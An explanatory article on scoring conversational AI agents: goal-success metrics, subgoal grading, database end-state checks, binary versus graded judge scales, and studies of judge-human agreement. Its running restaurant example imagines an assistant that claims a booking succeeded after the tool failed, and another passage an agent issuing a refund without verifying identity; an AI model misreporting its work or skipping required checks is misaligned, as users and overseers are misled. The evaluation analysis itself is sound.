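hamel.dev's *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* recommends defining a precise success rule for each task. Products differ in how much of that rule the developer has to write. Galtea's *User Objective Accomplished* is a metric for which the developer states the user's goal and the judge decides whether the conversation fulfilled it. This removes the guesswork about what the user wanted, but the judge still has to decide what counts as fulfilling it.

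Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator* offers both approaches. In its basic mode, the judge infers the user's goals and returns Yes only if the agent achieved all of them. In assertion mode, the developer writes assertions about what the agent should do, and the judge returns SUCCESS or FAILURE depending on whether the agent's behaviour satisfies them, without inferring any goals.

The documentation's examples show that the two modes can apply different standards. In an example for the basic mode, a user needs to book a flight from New York to Los Angeles. The agent finds some flights and asks, "Would you like me to book one?" The conversation ends there, and the verdict is No because there is no booking. The example for assertion mode involves a flight to Paris. Its assertions are that the agent confirmed the destination, confirmed the date, and provided "a booking confirmation or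 next steps". An agent could satisfy all three without booking anything if it confirmed both details, listed some flights and offered to book one. These assertions are more exact than an inferred goal, but they set a lower standard.

The New York agent's No is debatable. Asking before spending a customer's money is good practice, but in the documentation's sample code the agent gets only one message from the user, so an agent that asks would never receive an answer. A developer who sees a low success rate on such a test should check whether the agent failed or the script ended too early.

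Another design divides the outcome into subgoals. Chong and colleagues write each one as a "grading note", a short statement such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge grades each note separately, several times over, and the majority verdict counts. An agent's progress on a task is the number of subgoals it achieved divided by the total. For the restaurant, the notes might be:

1. The agent searches for Chinese restaurants with a table at 8:00pm.
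2. It lets the user choose between the results.
3. It books the restaurant that the user chose.
4. It tells the user truthfully whether the booking succeeded.

If the booking tool fails and the assistant claims it worked, the assistant has completed the first two of four steps, so its progress is 50%. Chong and colleagues let the developer set the progress that counts as success. This conversation fails at a threshold of 100% but passes at 50%, even though the user wrongly believes they have a table.

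Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the researchers run each task several times and report the best result in their headline figures. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. A customer normally gets only one conversation, so 50% is the relevant figure for them.

### A different metric with the same name

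DeepEval's *Goal Accuracy* infers the user's goals, but unlike the Ragas metrics, it averages a goal score and a plan score by default. The plan score covers how good the agent's plan was and how closely the agent followed it. A conversation passes if the average is at least 0.5, unless the developer changes the threshold.

In the failed restaurant booking, the assistant followed a sound plan of searching, offering a choice and then booking, until the tool failed. If the judge gives the plan 1 and the goal 0, the average is 0.5, which is just high enough to pass under DeepEval's default settings. According to DeepEval's page, a conversation can score low if the agent never accomplished the goal. That is true, but a complete failure with a perfect plan still passes.

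The result also depends on the mode. DeepEval can use a separate scoring model called Jev for the whole judgment. Jev answers two questions about the goal and one about the plan, and the goal questions make up three quarters of the score. In this mode, the same booking would score 0.25 and fail. Strict mode requires a perfect score, so an agent that achieved the goal clumsily would fail too.

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) use one judge for whether the agent fulfilled the goal and others for the quality of its plan and whether it followed the plan. They point out that an agent can reach the goal by a roundabout path, or follow its plan exactly without solving the user's problem. An average of the scores wouldn't show which of these happened, so a score that leaves out the plan is a better measure of how many users got what they came for. The paper uses logs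 from research, coding and data analysis agents rather than customer conversations, but the same reasoning applies to both.

### Choices that change the verdict

Even when everyone agrees on what the user wanted, the verdict can depend on rules that the developer may not have thought about.

Strands fails a conversation if the agent achieved only part of the goal, and suggests a separate helpfulness metric for developers who want to give partial credit. This rule makes sense for a booking, which is useless unless completed, but less sense for a customer who got good answers to four out of five questions.

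When a user has several goals, Strands requires success on every one, and Amazon has a stricter rule that every turn must succeed. Requiring success on everything lowers the pass rate when users ask for more. If an agent achieves each goal 90% of the time, and its successes are independent, it will complete only 0.9³ = 73% of conversations with three goals. The alternative is to count goals instead of conversations. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* has an entry for goal accuracy whose formula starts from the number of goals achieved. If one user achieves two of three goals and another achieves their only goal, the agent has met 3 of 4 goals, or 75%, but has met all the goals of only one of the two users.

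Someone also has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins. In an example from Strands, the user wants the agent to find the cheapest flight to Paris, book it and email the confirmation. The result is the same whether this is one goal or three if all three tasks must succeed, but it differs considerably if the developer counts the goals achieved.

A customer may ask a bank's chatbot for a credit limit that the bank's rules don't allow. If the chatbot correctly refuses, the customer hasn't achieved their goal, so goal accuracy, taken literally, is 0. A developer who provides a reference can instead define the correct outcome as a refusal with an explanation. A score of 1 then means that the chatbot handled the request properly, even though the customer didn't get what they wanted. It seems best to report these two kinds of success separately. Without a reference, the judge needs the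 bank's rules to determine whether the refusal was justified.

Instructions that protect against invented tool calls can also lead a judge to the wrong verdict. Chong and colleagues tell their judge to mark a subgoal incomplete if the agent's log is blank or contains no relevant tools, even if the agent's replies are correct. A judge that followed this literally would fail an agent that correctly refused a request without needing to look anything up.

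The bank's credit-limit conversation failed the criterion about repeated requests. But in Strands, the judge decides whether the user had achieved their goals by the end of the session, so having to ask twice would not count against the chatbot. Openlayer treats repeated requests as a bad sign within the goal verdict. Judging repetition and goal achievement separately is clearer, because a developer can then tell a slow success from a failure.

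Chong and colleagues measure the delay separately by dividing the agent's final progress by the number of turns it took. An agent that completes everything in two turns scores 0.5, and one that needs four turns scores 0.25. A second measure, the area under a plot of progress against turns, also rewards early progress. If two agents each complete four subgoals in four turns, both score 0.25 on the first measure. But if one completes three subgoals in the first turn and the other completes one per turn, the first agent's area is 2.75 and the second's is 2.0. The calculation assumes that an agent can't undo a completed step, but an agent can make a booking and later cancel it by mistake. Slow progress also isn't always the agent's fault, since a vague customer needs more turns than a precise one.

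### Checking the end state with a program

The most reliable way to check whether a booking exists is to look in the booking system. *τ-bench*, a 2024 benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, does this for simulated customer service. In each test, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools that can change a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. What the agent says it did doesn't affect this comparison.

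In the restaurant example, this would catch both failures that a judge can miss, where the assistant reports a booking after an error or the tool confirms a booking without making one. Comparing the whole database also reveals unwanted changes, such as a second booking, that would be missed by only checking whether the user has a table at 8:00pm.

Programs can check real outcomes as well as simulated ones. GitHub's *Outcomes* describes a system that does this for automated software workflows rather than conversations. The system records what later happened to a workflow's output, such as whether someone merged or closed a pull request (a proposed change to the code). It bases these records on the state of the repository, not on the workflow's assessment of itself. The records still need interpretation, because a team might close a good pull request when its priorities change.

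A database check can't detect a failure that doesn't affect the records, such as the bank chatbot's impossible explanation for the declined purchase. It also gives little information about how the agent reached the result. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a result can look correct even when the agent took unsafe or invalid actions. For example, an agent that issues the right refund without verifying the customer's identity could leave the same refund in the database as one that follows the rules.

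The test is also weak when the correct response is to refuse, because the database should then stay unchanged. An agent that refuses politely and explains the rule will pass, but so will an agent that crashes after the first message. The test therefore also needs to check what the agent told the customer.

The opposite error, failing a good conversation, occurs when more than one outcome is acceptable. If the expected database contains a booking at Golden Dragon, an agent that books Jade Palace at the user's request will fail. Test designers can prevent this by giving the simulated customer instructions precise enough that only one outcome is right. Conversations with real customers have no such instructions and no expected database, so a bank can use a program to check whether a customer received a refund, but not whether the customer wanted one.

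Chong and colleagues replaced database checks with grading notes partly because every benchmark had its own checking method, which made it hard to use one system for all of them. Grading notes also work for agents that only provide information and never change a database. However, the judge's verdict then depends on the log being accurate.

Where a database is available, a developer can divide the work between a program and a judge. In the restaurant example, a program could confirm that the user has exactly one booking, at Golden Dragon for 8:00pm. A judge could check that the user chose Golden Dragon and that the assistant reported the booking truthfully. Neither could check whether Golden Dragon was the nearest best Chinese restaurant without distances and ratings, which the search tool never returned.

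## Experiments comparing yes-or-no verdicts with graded scores

Husain's case for pass-or-fail verdicts rests on his experience with clients, so it needs to be tested experimentally. The ideal experiment would have the same judge grade the same conversations twice, once with a yes-or-no question and once on a scale, and compare both sets of grades with people's. The closest experiments so far use single answers, research reports or agents' plans instead of whole conversations, and several of them did not include a yes-or-no question for the judge.

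### What two levels cost

Converting graded scores into passes and fails discards information. Suppose the quality of a bank's conversations follows a bell curve, and a judge scores it on a fine scale. If the developer splits the scores into passes and fails at the median, their correlation with any other measure shrinks to √(2/π), or about 80%, of its original size. A score that correlated 0.50 with customers' ratings would correlate only 0.40 after the split. To detect the relationship equally well, the developer would need about 157 conversations for every 100 needed before (1 / 0.798² = 1.57).

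Converting graded scores to pass-or-fail verdicts lowers the correlation more the further the pass mark is from the middle. The factor that multiplies the correlation is the height of the standard bell curve at the pass mark divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of conversations that pass. If 90% pass, the factor is 0.1755 / 0.30 = 0.585, and the correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.29.

The loss is smaller if the scale's finer distinctions are mostly noise, and nothing is lost when the outcome has only two states, such as a booking existing or not.

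A pass rate also has a sampling error. If 70 of 100 conversations pass, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, so the 95% margin is about 9 points, from 61% to 79%. Halving the margin takes four times as many conversations. When a developer compares two versions of a chatbot on 100 separate conversations each, the margin on the difference is about 13 points, so a rise from 70% to 78% could easily be chance. Testing both versions on the same scenarios usually narrows this margin. These margins don't account for the judge's mistakes.

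### The same question in three formats

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. The researchers had three judge models grade 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts, using several grading formats for every response. The grading instructions always listed helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity as things to consider. Only the last line changed, requesting ACCEPT or REJECT, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared the results with GPT-4's scores for the same responses. The ranges below cover the three judges.

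| Format | Chance that two responses tie | Prompts where the top score is tied | Rank correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 0.52–0.64 |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 0.43–0.69 |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 0.53–0.72 |

Across the three judges, the accept-or-reject correlation ranged from 85% to 97% of the 0-to-100 correlation. The loss is smaller than the median-split calculation suggests, although these are rank correlations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The judge that agreed least with GPT-4 did better with accept or reject (0.52) than with 1 to 5 (0.43), which fits Husain's view that judges can struggle with the middle of a scale. The other two did better with 1 to 5.

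Judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values on the finest scale, which ran from 0 to 100, and at least three quarters of their scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues estimate the number of levels a judge effectively uses by dividing 1 by the chance of a tie. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale had 7 to 10 levels, two to three times as many as the 1-to-5 scale, which had 3 to 4.

Whether ties matter depends on what the verdicts are for. Gondara and colleagues wanted to select the best response to each prompt as training data. With accept-or-reject verdicts, several responses usually tied for the top score and the choice between them was random, so the researchers recommend either of the scales over a binary verdict. A bank that only wants a pass rate doesn't need to rank the conversations that passed. But if 200 of its 1,000 conversations fail and its staff have time to review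 only 50, they can't use pass-or-fail verdicts to find the worst 50.

The choice of statistic can reverse the result. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of items. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a binary judge accepts A and B and rejects C. It gets two of the three pairs right and ties the other. Tau-a divides by all three pairs, including the tie, and gives 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b uses a smaller denominator to adjust for the tie and gives 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. Of the three formats tested, accept or reject ranked first for two of the three judges on tau-b, but last for every judge on tau-a.

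The choice of format may make little practical difference. When the researchers trained small models on the responses each format had selected, the models trained on accept-or-reject selections were usually slightly worse, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to binary verdicts. It used graded scores from another language model as the standard, so it doesn't show which format agrees best with people. The question "Is this response of acceptable quality?" is also much vaguer than the specific criteria Husain recommends. A yes-or-no answer might lose less when the judge is asked something specific, such as whether the customer had to repeat a request.

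### Comparisons between numerical scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six judge models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, on material such as toxic language, summaries and answers to MT-Bench questions. The researchers used the intraclass correlation to compare the models' average score for each item with the students' average. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this measure falls if one group consistently scores higher than the other.

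| Scale | Agreement between judges and people | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but this doesn't show that fewer levels are better, because raters could use fractions on every scale. They could express 70 out of 100 exactly as 3.5 out of 5, so the experiment varied the range of the numbers and not how many levels there were. Agreement was also higher on the 0–100 scale than on the 0–10 scale, which would be odd if coarser scales improved agreement. The study had no yes-or-no condition, so it can't show whether binary verdicts would have done better still.

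The best scale also varied with the task. On the MT-Bench answers, the items closest to a conversation with an assistant, agreement was 0.57 on the 0–10 scale and 0.52 on the 0–5 scale. With only 25 items per benchmark, that difference could be chance. In a more informative test on the full benchmarks, Li and colleagues checked whether each judge gave the same item equivalent scores on all three scales. Agreement between scales averaged 0.95 for toxic language but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Changing the scale therefore changes how judges rate open-ended answers, and a developer can't assume that 4 out of 5 means the same as 80 out of 100.

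Other evidence suggests that a judge may be able to distinguish three levels. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, ELITR-Bench, in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ratings fell into only three distinct groups (1–2, 3–5 and 6–10). The judge in *Conversation-as-Data RAG* therefore uses 0, 1 and 2. The ELITR-Bench result is evidence against a ten-point scale, but it also suggests that a yes-or-no verdict would have lost a distinction GPT-4 could make.

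### Two levels against three

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to offer strong evidence for using two levels rather than three. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 human-written criteria. Nine human annotators and three judge models assessed 303 reports from three research agents, marking each criterion "satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied". For the binary comparison, the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Macro F1 between judges and people was 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish good reports from bad ones.

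Part of this gap arises because random guessing gets a higher macro F1 with two classes (about 0.50) than with three (about 0.33), if all classes are equally common. The average two-level score of 0.73 is 46% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 32% for the average three-level score of 0.55. The gap is therefore smaller after adjusting for chance, though it remains.

Merging two classes also hides disagreements between them. Suppose people and a judge mark 100 criteria as follows:

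| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: satisfied** | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| **People: partial** | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **People: not satisfied** | 2 | 6 | 22 |

The F1 scores for the three classes are 0.84, 0.40 and 0.73, for a macro F1 of 0.66. Merging "partial" into "not satisfied" turns the 12 cases in which one side chose "partial" and the other "not satisfied" into agreements. Both remaining classes then have an F1 of 0.84, so macro F1 rises by 0.18 without any change to the original verdicts.

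The real data suggest that judges and people have trouble agreeing on what counts as partial. The data can't show that a judge would do better if it had to choose between yes and no, because the grading prompt that Sharma and colleagues publish offers all three levels. Without the middle option, a judge might pass some of the reports it had called partial.

The agents ranked in the same order with two levels as with three. Their scores were 6 to 8 percentage points lower with two levels, because partial successes no longer earned half marks. When a language model rewrote the criteria to make them more detailed, two-level macro F1 fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. That drop is about as large as the gap between two and three levels, and the number of classes can't explain it because it didn't change.

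Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) also recoded old verdicts in *AgentJudgeBench*, but they recommend the opposite, keeping three levels because converting the middle grade to a 0 or a 1 destroys information. Six judges graded agents' plans for calling software tools, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four measures, and the researchers compared these grades with a program's scores. When they converted every 0.5 into a 0 or a 1, GPT-OSS-20B rose from fifth place to first, GPT-5.4 rose from fourth to second, and QwQ-32B lost the top position. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.03.

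The conversion, however, used the program's score as an answer key. A judge's 0.5 became 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and 1 otherwise, so every 0.5 counted as correct. The two judges that rose to the top had used 0.5 for 27–28% of their verdicts, compared with 12–19% for the others. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that this rule inflates the scores of judges that often answer 0.5. The change in ranking therefore shows the effect of the rule, and gives little indication of how the judges would rank if they had to answer yes or no.

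Their data on disagreements are more useful. In the two pairs of judges they examined closely, about 95% or more of the disagreements involved at least one 0.5. One judge gave 0 and the other gave 1 in less than 1% of all verdicts. This supports Husain's complaint that raters disagree about middle values. But removing the middle value wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement. Two judges who are unsure about a plan might now give it 0.5 and 1, but give it 0 and 1 if forced to choose.

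### Arize's tests

Arize AI, a company that sells evaluation software, has done much to promote the advice to avoid numerical scores. In an article for the company, Jolley and a co-author tested GPT-4, Claude and Mixtral on passages in which they had misspelled a known share of the words. The models scored each passage from 0 to 10, where 3 meant 30% of the words were misspelled. GPT-4 gave a 10 to every passage with at least 10% of its words misspelled. When asked to score the share of sentences that expressed sadness, it gave a 10 to every passage where that share was above 30%.

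These results show that the models were bad at estimating proportions, which an ordinary program could calculate, but they are weak evidence about how well models judge whether a customer got help. The test also had no yes-or-no condition, and the article says only that categorical verdicts are probably promising. Arize AI's *How To Navigate Binary vs Score Evals*, an announcement for a later event, describes the findings as clearly favoring binary verdicts.

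The company repeated the work on newer models in September 2025, and Husain reviewed the article. According to a summary in Plushcap's *Testing binary vs score evals on the latest models*, numerical scores had become somewhat more consistent but still bunched together, while binary verdicts and letter grades were more stable. Because letter grades are also a scale, the retest supports using a few clearly labelled levels rather than a long range of numbers, but it does not show that two levels are best. *Evaluation types*, in Arize AI's product documentation, also recommends categories, "especially multi-class" ones, over scores.

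### Whether several checks recover the lost detail

Husain addresses the loss of information by asking several yes-or-no questions and counting the passes. In principle this works well. Suppose each check has a correlation of 0.50 with the overall quality of a conversation, and the checks make independent errors. The number passed out of five then has a correlation of 5 × 0.5 / √(25 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.75) = 0.79 with quality. Using five checks also reduces sampling error. If 70% of the checks pass across 100 conversations, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 9 for a single check. This allows for the correlation of 0.25 between any two checks on the same conversation.

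Both benefits depend on the checks being different. Five rewordings of the same question would usually pass or fail together, so the count would nearly always be 0 or 5 and the margin would stay close to 9 points. A judge that misreads the conversation may also get several checks wrong at once.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested yes-or-no scoring with 12 judge models. People broke broad qualities such as coherence into narrower ones and wrote yes-or-no questions for them. GPT-4o then added more questions and filtered out poor ones. The score was the share of questions answered yes. The researchers compared this method with G-Eval, in which the judge rates each quality, typically from 1 to 5. The closest of these tests to conversation grading used Topical-Chat, a dataset of dialogues in which people had rated individual replies.

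On Topical-Chat, the checklist's rank correlation with human ratings was higher than G-Eval's for 10 of the 12 judges. With GPT-4o it rose from 0.52 to 0.64, but with Mistral-Small it fell from 0.58 to 0.47. The judges also agreed more with one another when using the checklist, though the size of the gain depends on the measure. Across all 12, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.06 to 0.45, but Fleiss' kappa rose only from 0.34 to 0.45. Both measures correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but allow more than two raters. Among the three GPT models, Fleiss' kappa rose only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54.

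CheckEval is good evidence for checklists, but not for the claim that a single yes-or-no verdict beats a scale. It changes the answer format but also replaces one broad question with many narrow ones, and its final score is graded. Lee and colleagues report that the answer format alone doesn't account for the better agreement between judges, so the narrower questions may well explain much of it.

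An example from Lee and colleagues shows what a checklist can miss. In a conversation about concerts, one person says that a band played so loudly that New Zealand's earthquake monitors picked it up. The chatbot replies vaguely that this sounds familiar and must have been cool. Human raters gave the reply full marks for naturalness, G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5, and the checklist gave it 0.88. They count this as a success because the checklist came closer to the human score. But most of the eight questions covered things like grammar, repetition and jargon, which almost any bland reply would pass. The only "no" was for relevance to the topic, and that question had the same weight as one about grammar.

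Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, found less benefit. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight judge models used them either to choose between two responses or to rate a response from 1 to 5. The researchers tested whether checklists helped when used only where a judge's repeated answers had been inconsistent. This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist when judges chose between responses, and in none when they gave ratings.

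The two studies don't directly contradict each other. In Furuhashi and colleagues' experiment, the judge answered the checklist and then chose an overall rating, with no fixed rule for weighing the answers, whereas CheckEval calculates the score from the answers. CheckEval also starts from questions written by people, while Furuhashi and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the whole checklist. Their human standard was unreliable too, since the experts' ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Still, the result suggests that adding a checklist to a rating prompt won't necessarily improve the rating.

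Length is a further problem for conversations. Lee and colleagues expect yes-or-no questions to work less well on longer texts, where one part may be good and another poor. A criterion such as "responds to every request" fails both a chatbot that misses one request in ten and one that ignores them all, unless the judge grades each request separately. The judge could do this in a single prompt. In a pilot test, Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference in performance between asking several questions in one prompt and asking them one at a time, although they were grading short texts.

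## Agreement between judges and human raters, and its limits

Most of the experiments on answer formats used single answers or reports. Other studies have compared judges with people on multi-turn conversations, but in the best-known ones the judge grades only the assistant's last reply. Agreement in these studies ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than chance.

### Criteria written for a single conversation

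In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on 5,000 health conversations, many with only one user message. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for what the model's next reply should include or avoid, and GPT-4.1 decided whether each reply met them. To check GPT-4.1's grading, physicians graded replies on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians' verdicts was 0.71, compared with about 0.50 for random guessing. The physicians disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the average physician in five of the seven subject areas. The check left out the thousands of criteria that individual physicians wrote for single conversations, so it is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applied those.

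Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a specific criterion helps a judge agree with human raters. Their benchmark, *MultiChallenge*, tests whether a model can use what the user said several turns earlier. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy and later ask for a dessert recipe. A judge given the conversation and only a general instruction to assess the last reply agreed with human raters about 37% of the time. Agreement rose to about 94% when the judge received a yes-or-no question that a person had written for that conversation, such as "Is the recipe free of nuts?"

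Agreement of 37% is worse than tossing a coin. The researchers had chosen conversations that leading models get wrong, so a judge that overlooked the same details as those models would pass replies that people failed. When the judge is given a written question, a person has already read the conversation and found the detail that matters, and the judge only has to check the reply against it. The 94% agreement is therefore a good guide to scripted tests, where a developer can write the question in advance. Live conversations, such as a bank's, come with no such question, so the judge has to notice a forgotten request by itself.

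*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single question with several short criteria. It contains 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns, collected from 47 speakers, and 1,712 criteria such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". People and six judge models graded the text of the last reply. Cohen's kappa between judge and human verdicts ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for o4-mini, and macro F1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94. *HealthBench* calculated macro F1 in the same way, so the gap between its 0.71 and the 0.94 here probably has more to do with the criteria than with the statistics. Checking whether a reply mentions leather takes less judgment than deciding whether medical advice suits a patient.

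Two features of the study make high agreement more likely. First, the contributors wrote their criteria after watching GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro fail, and the comparison with human raters used replies from the same two models. Another model might fail in ways that the criteria don't cover or that are harder to grade. Second, the contributors had to leave out general requirements for a good reply, which graders would be most likely to dispute.

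A reply must meet every criterion to pass, so small disagreements add up. Each conversation has 3.8 criteria on average. If the judge and a person agree on 93% of criteria, and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree on at least one criterion in 24% of conversations (1 − 0.93^3.8). The overall verdict will differ in fewer conversations, because a reply that fails two criteria still fails if the judge wrongly passes one of them.

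### Judging what happened during the conversation

*SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had judges assess the dialogue as well as its result. A simulated user requests a scientific calculation but leaves out something important or contradicts itself. The assistant can ask questions before it writes a final description of the task. The judge receives the dialogue, the final description and a list of the planted problems. One expert and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded the same 80 conversations. The ranges below cover the three judge models.

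| What the judge decided | Raw agreement with the expert | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the final description resolve every planted problem? | 87.5% | 0.64–0.70 |
| Did the assistant also raise every problem with the user first? | 71–76% | 0.47–0.55 |
| Did the assistant stay consistent with what the user had said? | 69–85% | 0.10–0.22 |
| Did the assistant explicitly warn of the contradictions? (40 cases) | 45–53% | 0.14–0.19 |
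| Does the final description preserve what the user intended? | 51–68% | 0.05–0.09 |

An example shows how the top two questions differ. A user asks for the steady heat flow through a slab but supplies an equation in which the temperature changes over time. The assistant asks about the slab's length and end temperatures, then uses the steady version of the equation without comment. The final description is correct, but the user never learns that the request contradicted itself. A judge can answer the first question by comparing one short document with a list, but to answer the second it has to search the dialogue for each problem and decide whether what the assistant asked was close enough to count.

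Judges sometimes get this wrong even when the dialogue is clear. In another case, the user wants to apply Bernoulli's equation to a hydraulic jump, where fast-flowing water suddenly slows and rises. The assistant points out that the equation assumes no energy loss, while a jump loses a lot of energy. The user agrees to use a different equation, and the assistant then asks whether the channel bed is horizontal. The expert and Claude Sonnet 4.6 credited the assistant with raising the problem. GPT-5.2 did not, apparently because the later question was about something else.

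Agreement on the second question is probably also lower because the question is all-or-nothing. The judges agreed closely with the expert on the *share* of problems the assistant had raised, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. But if the expert finds that the assistant raised all five problems and the judge finds that it raised only four, their shares differ by just 0.2, yet they give opposite answers on whether it raised every problem.

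The question about intent has no list to check against, so a judge has to decide how much an assistant may change before the result becomes a different task. The expert and the judges often disagreed about that limit. With 80 cases, the kappas are imprecise. The 95% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro run from 0.40 to 0.83 on the first question and from 0.31 to 0.63 on the second, so chance could explain the gap between them. The interval on intent ends at 0.22, well below the start of the first. The researchers also selected the cases to include a set number of each outcome, so the kappas might differ for an ordinary mix of conversations.

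In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with several experts instead of one. They recorded one-minute conversations between two speech models with assigned roles, such as a doctor and a patient. Claude Opus 5 read the transcripts and decided whether each model had kept to its role, answering yes, partly or no, with "partly" counted as a pass. Five experts listened to 100 of the conversations and answered the same question, giving 140 ratings in total. Claude Opus 5 matched the experts' majority verdict on 89% of these, and Claude Sonnet 5 matched it on 85%. The experts agreed with one another 77–88% of the time.

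The majority of five experts is steadier than any one of them, so this result doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. Suppose each expert independently gives the right verdict 90% of the time. Two experts would then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of ratings. The majority would be right on 99%, so an equally good sixth expert would match it on about 89%. The judge therefore did about as well as one more expert would have. That is a good result, but it covers only role-keeping in very short conversations. Counting "partly" as a pass also hides some disagreement, since the experts gave that answer 40% less often than Claude Opus 5 did.

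Much of the variation in agreement comes from how easy each criterion is to check. Agreement was highest when the judge had to look for one named thing in a short text. It was lower when the judge had to search a dialogue, and lowest when it had to decide how large a change must be to matter. Comparisons between studies are rough because the judges, raters and failure rates all differ. The table above is better evidence because the same judges and the same expert graded the same conversations.

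Another result from Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. In one task, two speakers had to choose between two options, such as restaurants for a team dinner. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 86% of the time on whether the speakers had reached a decision. In the 387 conversations with a decision, they named the same option every time. Sonnet counted a hedged agreement as a decision more often than Opus did. A judge of goal achievement similarly has to decide whether a customer who responds to an offer with "I suppose that could work" has accepted it.

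### When judges agree with one another

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers check judges against other judges. Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hy-MultiTurn*, using 209 tasks in Chinese set in dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one dialogue, the user mentions early on that their couch is covered in cat hair and much later asks for flower recommendations. A good reply leaves out lilies, which are toxic to cats. Three judge models made a total of 77,481 decisions about whether replies met specific criteria. Fleiss' kappa between the judges was 0.835, and pairs of judges agreed 94% of the time on average.

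These figures don't measure how often the judges were right. The researchers had people spot-check apparent failures when they selected the tasks, but report no agreement rate between the judges and human raters. Three judges can agree because they all make the same mistake. If a chatbot misstates a card's annual fee, for example, three judges without the bank's price list will probably all accept the figure.

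In the role-keeping study, Claude Opus 5 differed from the expert majority on 15 of the 140 ratings and Claude Sonnet 5 differed on 21, but the two models differed from each other on only 12. Since each rating was a pass or a fail, the models must have given the same verdict against the experts on (15 + 21 − 12) / 2 = 12 ratings. A developer who used Sonnet to check Opus would have caught only 3 of the 15 ratings on which Opus differed from the experts.

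Judges that agree on most decisions can still produce different scores. In Ye and colleagues' results, Qwen 3.6 gave the tested models an average of 64%, compared with 59% from GPT-5.2. The gap was widest, at 61% to 51%, on tasks where the assistant should not take an action because the user's stated conditions for it haven't been met. On those tasks, a reply that fails the central criterion scores zero overall, so a few disagreements about that criterion can change the average substantially. The three judges ranked the 22 tested model configurations in almost the same order, so any of them could be used to choose between models, but each would give a different estimate of a chatbot's true pass rate.

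### What agreement with people can prove

A criterion may allow several reasonable readings, so two careful raters may reach different verdicts on the same conversation without either being wrong. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases. Comparisons between a judge and human raters usually assume instead that each conversation has one right verdict.

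One of Somasekharan and colleagues' cases shows how this happens. The assistant tells the user that the case description calls for one type of element and the input file uses another, then asks which is correct. The criterion is whether the assistant explicitly warned of the contradiction rather than only raising it indirectly through a question. The expert and GPT-5.2 counted this as an explicit warning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Both verdicts are defensible because the assistant stated the contradiction and also asked a question about it.

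Making human raters choose one verdict when either is reasonable can make the worse judge look better. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations have a clear verdict, and either verdict is reasonable for the other 20. The raters fail all 20. Judge A is right about every clear conversation but passes the 20 unclear ones, so it agrees with the raters on 80 conversations. Judge B gets 10 clear conversations wrong but fails the unclear ones, so it agrees with them on 90.

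| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear conversations judged correctly (of 80) | 80 | 70 |
| Unclear conversations that match the raters' choice (of 20) | 0 | 20 |
| Agreement if raters must choose one verdict | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement if raters may accept both verdicts | 100% | 90% |

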